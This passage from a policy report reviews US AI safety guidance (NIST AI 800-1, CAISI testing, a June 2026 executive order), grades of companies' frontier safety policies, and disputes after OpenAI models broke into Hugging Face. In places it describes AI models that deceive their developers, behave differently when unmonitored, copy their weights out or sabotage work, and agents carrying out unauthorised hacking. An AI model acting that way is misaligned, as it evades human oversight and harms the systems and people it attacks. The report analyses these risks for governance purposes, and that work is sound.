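
NIST didn't take up MIRI's request, so the guidance still covers only deliberate misuse.

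### A gap between the definition and the guidance

That limit doesn't fit the definition NIST kept from Executive Order 14110, under which a model can count as dual-use if it can evade human control through deception. Suppose a model has no unusual ability in biology or hacking but is very good at hiding its actions from its developer. It meets the definition, but the first objective in AI 800-1 calls for a list of malicious people who might misuse the model, and the developer has nobody to list.

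Some of the practices would help anyway. Strong security around the weights makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, and logs of its work inside the company could reveal sabotage. But a red team that tries to get past a model's refusals doesn't show whether the model would behave differently when there is no sign that it's being monitored.

For other risks, NIST refers developers to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile. The general functions in these documents also apply to loss of control, but a developer would have to work out for itself what to map and how to measure it.

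There was a practical case for a narrow document in 2025, because security specialists had decades of experience with criminals and hostile states and much less with AI systems that act against their developers. That case is weaker after the incidents of 2026, and NIST has begun to fill the gap. Its October guidance on control incidents contains ten voluntary practices in five phases, from preparation to reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One practice is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

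These practices apply to training and evaluation, so they don't cover agents that customers are already using. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its general guide to computer security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The update would address MIRI's concern about what to do after a failure more fully, but it still wouldn't tell developers how to judge beforehand whether a model is likely to cause one.

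### The unfinished draft

AI 800-1 appears never to have been finalised. As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry for the document, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, listed the close of comments on 15 March 2025 as the latest event. Comments continued to arrive after the change of president. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, submitted its comments the day before the deadline, drawing on its research into malicious use and into why organisations fail to comply with rules.

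Developers can still use the draft, since a final version would also have been voluntary. But it was written before the models of 2026, and a company that ignores it isn't ignoring final guidance. NIST warned in the draft that methods for testing models and their safeguards were changing quickly, so the draft becomes less useful each year it isn't revised.

The AI RMF is a finished document, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In January 2026 NIST was still presenting the framework as part of its AI work. The deletions would narrow the range of harms the framework mentions and wouldn't add thresholds for dangerous abilities.

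### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The office that wrote AI 800-1 has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In this official usage the phrase means AI in general, though elsewhere it usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

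Testing models has become a more prominent part of the centre's work than writing guidance for developers. The AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these 2026 agreements let the government test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

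Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. In classified settings, weapons experts can also use knowledge that they can't share with a company. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements give developers outside help with measurement, the fourth objective in AI 800-1.

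They do much less for the seventh, disclosure. Commercial secrecy is one obstacle, and CAISI has looked for technical ways round it. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on methods of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had since stopped publishing its research altogether. In August, members of Congress had started asking about the missing reports.

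The same investigation found that the centre is small and unstable. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political considerations could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer contact could bring it more influence and money. Without published results, outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

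Private test results can reveal a dangerous ability in time for a developer to change a release. But a company can't offer the public an unpublished government evaluation as strong evidence of safety, because outsiders can't see what the testers tried or how close the model came to failing.

### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate route for government testing. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

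- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public launch. A developer might give the government access in March, selected banks and power companies in April, and everyone else in June. The aim is to let defenders repair their systems before attackers can use a similar model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. Developers could send it the flaws their models find during testing.

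All of this is formally optional. The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing them.

The order doesn't mention AI 800-1 or the AI RMF, and it gives NIST only a minor role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on frontier models and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

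AI 800-1 covers a developer's work from before training until long after release, and applies to weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images, but it sets no level of ability at which any action is required. The order calls for a threshold, but only for cyber abilities and only in a classified process. Reaching that threshold makes a model eligible for early government access but doesn't require the developer to add any safeguards.

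A developer could use both AI 800-1 and the order. It could use its own tests under AI 800-1 to decide when to approach the government, and the government's assessment to correct its estimate of the risk. It would still need to decide by itself which safeguards are enough, and the order would not help with a model that is dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking.

Outsiders can't assess how well the arrangement works because the administration has kept the finished framework secret. In September the president also asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not explained how it will check whether they do.

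## How well companies follow these practices

It helps to judge separately whether a company has published a safety policy, whether the policy is good, and whether the company follows it. A company can publish a policy that commits it to very little, or write a strict one and then ignore it. Anyone can check what a company has published, but there is much less evidence about whether companies follow their policies, and a lot of it comes from the companies themselves, from former employees in dispute with them, or from investigations after an accident.

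### Who has published a policy

Twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a policy by December 2025, the date of the latest full count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI of China, Inflection AI of the United States, Mistral AI of France, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The other two are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

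The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, has newer information on two of the six. It lists Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral as still without a published framework almost 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the commitments, had none either.

A company with no public policy may still have a private one. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must give a framework to the AI Office.

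### Grading the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each policy received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

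The four parts of the grade count equally. The last column of the table shows the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the policies.

| Part (25% each) | What counts within it | Median | Highest score | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, search for unknown risks 20%, risk models 40% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
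| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds and rules 65% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, continuous monitoring 50% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

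OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they work or worked, helped G42 write its policy. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

The 54% for all best practices combined is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying each other's practices. Some of the best passages come from companies that don't build the most capable models. Amazon describes its protection of model weights in the most detail, G42 has a risk committee of senior managers, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. But Stelling and colleagues point out that ambitious promises may be easier to make for a company that faces less pressure to carry them out.

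The lowest scores were for:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and none scored above 10%.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against it was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- **Independent checks.** Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive in charge of risk.
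- **Freedom for outside evaluators.** All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with evaluators' findings.

### The missing numerical risk tolerance

All twelve companies scored 0% on stating a full numerical risk tolerance. As an example of such a tolerance, Stelling and colleagues give a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

Some policies specify a scale of harm but not an acceptable probability of it. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm also sets a scale of deaths and economic damage. A company could use xAI's wording whether it accepts a 10% yearly chance of $1 billion in damage, which is $100 million in expected damage a year, or a 0.1% chance, which is $1 million.

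The researchers also looked for a less demanding version, in which a company describes a harmful scenario in words and quantifies only its probability. No company scored above 10% on that either.

The lack of full numerical tolerances explains little of the low overall scores, because under the study's weights that criterion is worth only about 2.3 points out of 100 (25% × 35% × 80% × one third).

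### Where there is no agreed practice to grade

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing AI risk by cause: scientists haven't agreed on a method, developers' practices don't fit established risk management, or organisations apply a settled method badly or not at all. A low grade is clearly a criticism of the company only in the last case, because it is hard to blame a company for leaving out a practice that nobody knows how to carry out.

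Developers have no settled method for anticipating misuse. Ziosi and colleagues call the existing frameworks immature, particularly for advanced models, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. General standards offer limited help because they were mostly written for single-purpose AI systems. Developers do have a format for documenting a model's intended uses and limits, the model card, which dates from 2019, but they use it unevenly.

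The grades show a similar difference between governance and risk analysis. A company that combined the best governance practices in the twelve policies would score 75%, but one that combined the best risk analysis practices would score only 39%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, while Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. A zero for internal audit is therefore a stronger criticism than a zero for a numerical risk tolerance, although a company can say how much risk it would accept without having a reliable way to estimate it.

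### Do the grades reward paperwork?

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' policies, so a company could raise its score by writing more. They largely accept this criticism. Their scores may be too low for companies that do more than they publish, and too high for companies that make detailed promises and break them. They also checked whether a policy contains a practice, but not whether the practice would work, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold set so high that a model would become dangerous before reaching it.

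Careful readers can also disagree about what a policy promises. METR lists Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the companies with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's policy on halting 50%, the joint highest score, and Google DeepMind's 10%.

There are still good reasons to grade the documents. Governments increasingly rely on them, and California requires large developers to follow their own. Written promises also let outsiders see when a company lowers its standards and ask whether its practices have changed. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three review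 councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also stopped listing a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company clearly justified its changes. The changes may not have affected what happened inside the companies.

The Future of Life Institute's index gives more weight to conduct. A panel of seven experts grades companies using 37 indicators, which cover policies as well as safety incidents, test results and the treatment of whistleblowers. In July 2026, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel criticised all four top companies for weakening or dropping promises to unilaterally pause development.

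The index has its own weaknesses. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential. One indicator records whether a company's staff or leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, which measures their views on policy rather than how the company manages risk. The index also relies partly on companies' own reports. For example, Anthropic said in a survey that it had put most of its framework into practice, and the index does not describe any independent check of that answer.

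### Broken promises and disputed ones

A missing test report is one of the few lapses that anyone can see. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. Stelling and colleagues add that the model's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published the next month, omitted them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but such a change is among those that most need a public explanation.

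Other lapses become known only when a company reports them, as Anthropic did when it found that its biological weapons filters had been off for some of its own traffic for almost a year. A count of known lapses would therefore make the most open companies look the worst.

#### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face.

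According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin is concerned that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. OpenAI responds that the people in charge of each area all report to its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

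OpenAI's preparedness work was already divided among teams before 2026. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that when the preparedness team's previous head stepped down in spring 2025, a company spokesperson said that several teams shared the work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. Specialists in separate teams could do this work well if someone combines their findings before each release, but outsiders can't see whether anyone does.

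#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which the company had brought in to examine the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said he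 was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what their letter described and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

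The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI has not made clear whether it told the researchers what the additional breach was. He reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of the company's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but a company can also have a genuine reason to protect its secrets that it can't explain in public.

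The case can discourage other staff whichever account is true, because they don't know which conversations with an evaluator would get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its rules for such conversations without discussing the three people. In the grading study, OpenAI had scored only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its policy did not promise to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%.

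### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business conduct. The reported claims do not include a breach of SB 53.

California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the hack was one of at least 80 incidents. He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking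 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. More important, California wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models, test them in secure environments, and give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. If the state wins its deception claim, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their safety promises, but also a reason to make fewer.

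California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, but it does not appear to have publicly used these powers against a frontier developer.

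### What outsiders can verify

| Question | What the public can check | What requires inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company weakened its policy? | The old and new wording | Whether its practices changed too |
| Did it test the model properly? | Whether it published a test report, and when | How hard the testers tried, and what the company left out |
| Do the safeguards work? | Whether people can get past the filters on a public model | Whether the filters cover internal use, and how well the weights are protected |
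| Did leaders listen to their advisers? | Who makes the decision under the policy | What advice they received and rejected |
| Can staff raise concerns safely? | The written procedure | How the company treats people who use it |

SB 53 makes some of this easier to check. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a large developer must publish its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the results, by the time it releases a new frontier model. A company covered by the law could not legally repeat what xAI did with Grok 4. However, developers send reports of serious incidents and separate risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the public must rely on officials to notice a problem.

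The best evidence about companies' conduct comes from outside reviewers to whom a company gives internal access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that such reviewers need enough access, independence, expertise and resources. The company under review usually decides how much access reviewers get.

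Government demands for documents may not be enough either. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says the company has handed over little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to share information.
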